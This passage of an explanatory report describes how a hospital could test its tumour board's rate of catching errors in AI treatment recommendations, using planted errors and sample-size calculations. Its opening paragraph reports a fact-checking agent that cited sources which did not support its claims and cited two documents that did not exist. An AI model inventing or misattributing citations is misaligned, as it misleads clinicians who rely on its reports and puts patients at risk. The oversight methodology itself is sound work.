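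The oncologist found 75 errors that the fact-checking agent had missed or introduced. They included 15 wrong or imprecise recommendations, 12 missing recommendations and 17 false reasons for good recommendations. In 12 places the answer cited a real source for a claim the source didn't support, and in two places it cited a document that didn't exist. Because there was only one reviewer, we don't know how many more errors there were.

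This review took an average of 1 hour 35 minutes per patient. At that rate, a board with 40 patients would need about 63 hours. That figure overstates the burden, because a board can reject a bad treatment without checking every citation. But a long answer full of references is hard to check in two minutes, so a hospital might do better to have its software give a short recommendation and the few patient facts it depends on.

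### How a hospital could measure its own board's catch rate

A hospital can't learn from these studies how many AI errors its own board misses, so it would have to test the board with planted errors. In a similar test, *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) inserted treatment plans with simulated errors into chart rounds, the meetings where doctors review one another's radiotherapy plans. The doctors missed 45% of the errors, according to the review *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*. The errors didn't come from an AI, and the reviewers were mostly from one specialty, but this is the closest existing test of a clinical panel.

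The doctors caught 33% of the errors in the first five weeks of the study and 73% in the last four, as more of them learned about it. A hospital should therefore get panel members' consent to occasional test cases well in advance, then spread the cases over many months without announcing them.

The cases could come from former patients, with identifying details changed. Ideally, each wrong recommendation would be a real mistake by the hospital's software, in its usual style. Outside specialists should confirm, without consulting the board, that the recommendation is wrong and not just a less popular choice. Some errors should contradict a guideline, and others should conflict with a detail deep in the patient's file. For some cases, the organizers could give the decisive fact only to the nurse or radiologist before the meeting, to test whether it comes up in the discussion.

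An observer would record both whether anyone mentioned the error and what the board decided, because a board can approve a recommendation even after someone points out the error. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, a radiation therapist pointed out every planted error in a set of scans, but was distracted and approved all the scans anyway. The organizers would have to reveal each test case before anyone acted on the decision. They should also have outside specialists check a sample of the AI's ordinary recommendations to calculate the false rejection rate.

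The number of planted errors depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a margin of error $d$ at 95% confidence, the hospital needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,c(1-c)}{d^2}$$

planted errors, where $c$ is the expected catch rate. If the hospital has no idea what to expect, it can use $c = 0.5$, which gives the largest number.

| Margin of error | Planted errors needed |
|---|---|
| ±20 points | 25 |
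| ±15 points | 43 |
| ±10 points | 97 |
| ±5 points | 385 |

Ninety-seven errors would be a sensible target for one board. At two errors per weekly meeting and three minutes per case, the test would take about a year and use roughly five hours of meeting time. The hospital would need somewhat more cases if the board tends to catch or miss both errors in a meeting together. It would also need a separate sample for each kind of error if it wanted a precise rate for each. To estimate the false rejection rate with a margin of five points, it would need about 139 correct recommendations if the true rate is near 10%.

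The organizers could randomly present half of the cases without the AI's advice and see how often the board still chooses the same wrong treatment. This would show how much the advice itself misleads the board. They could also test a new procedure by randomly choosing which meetings use it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from 60% to 75%, they would need about 152 planted errors under each procedure. One board reviewing two errors a week would need about three years, so several hospitals would have to share the cases and pool their results.
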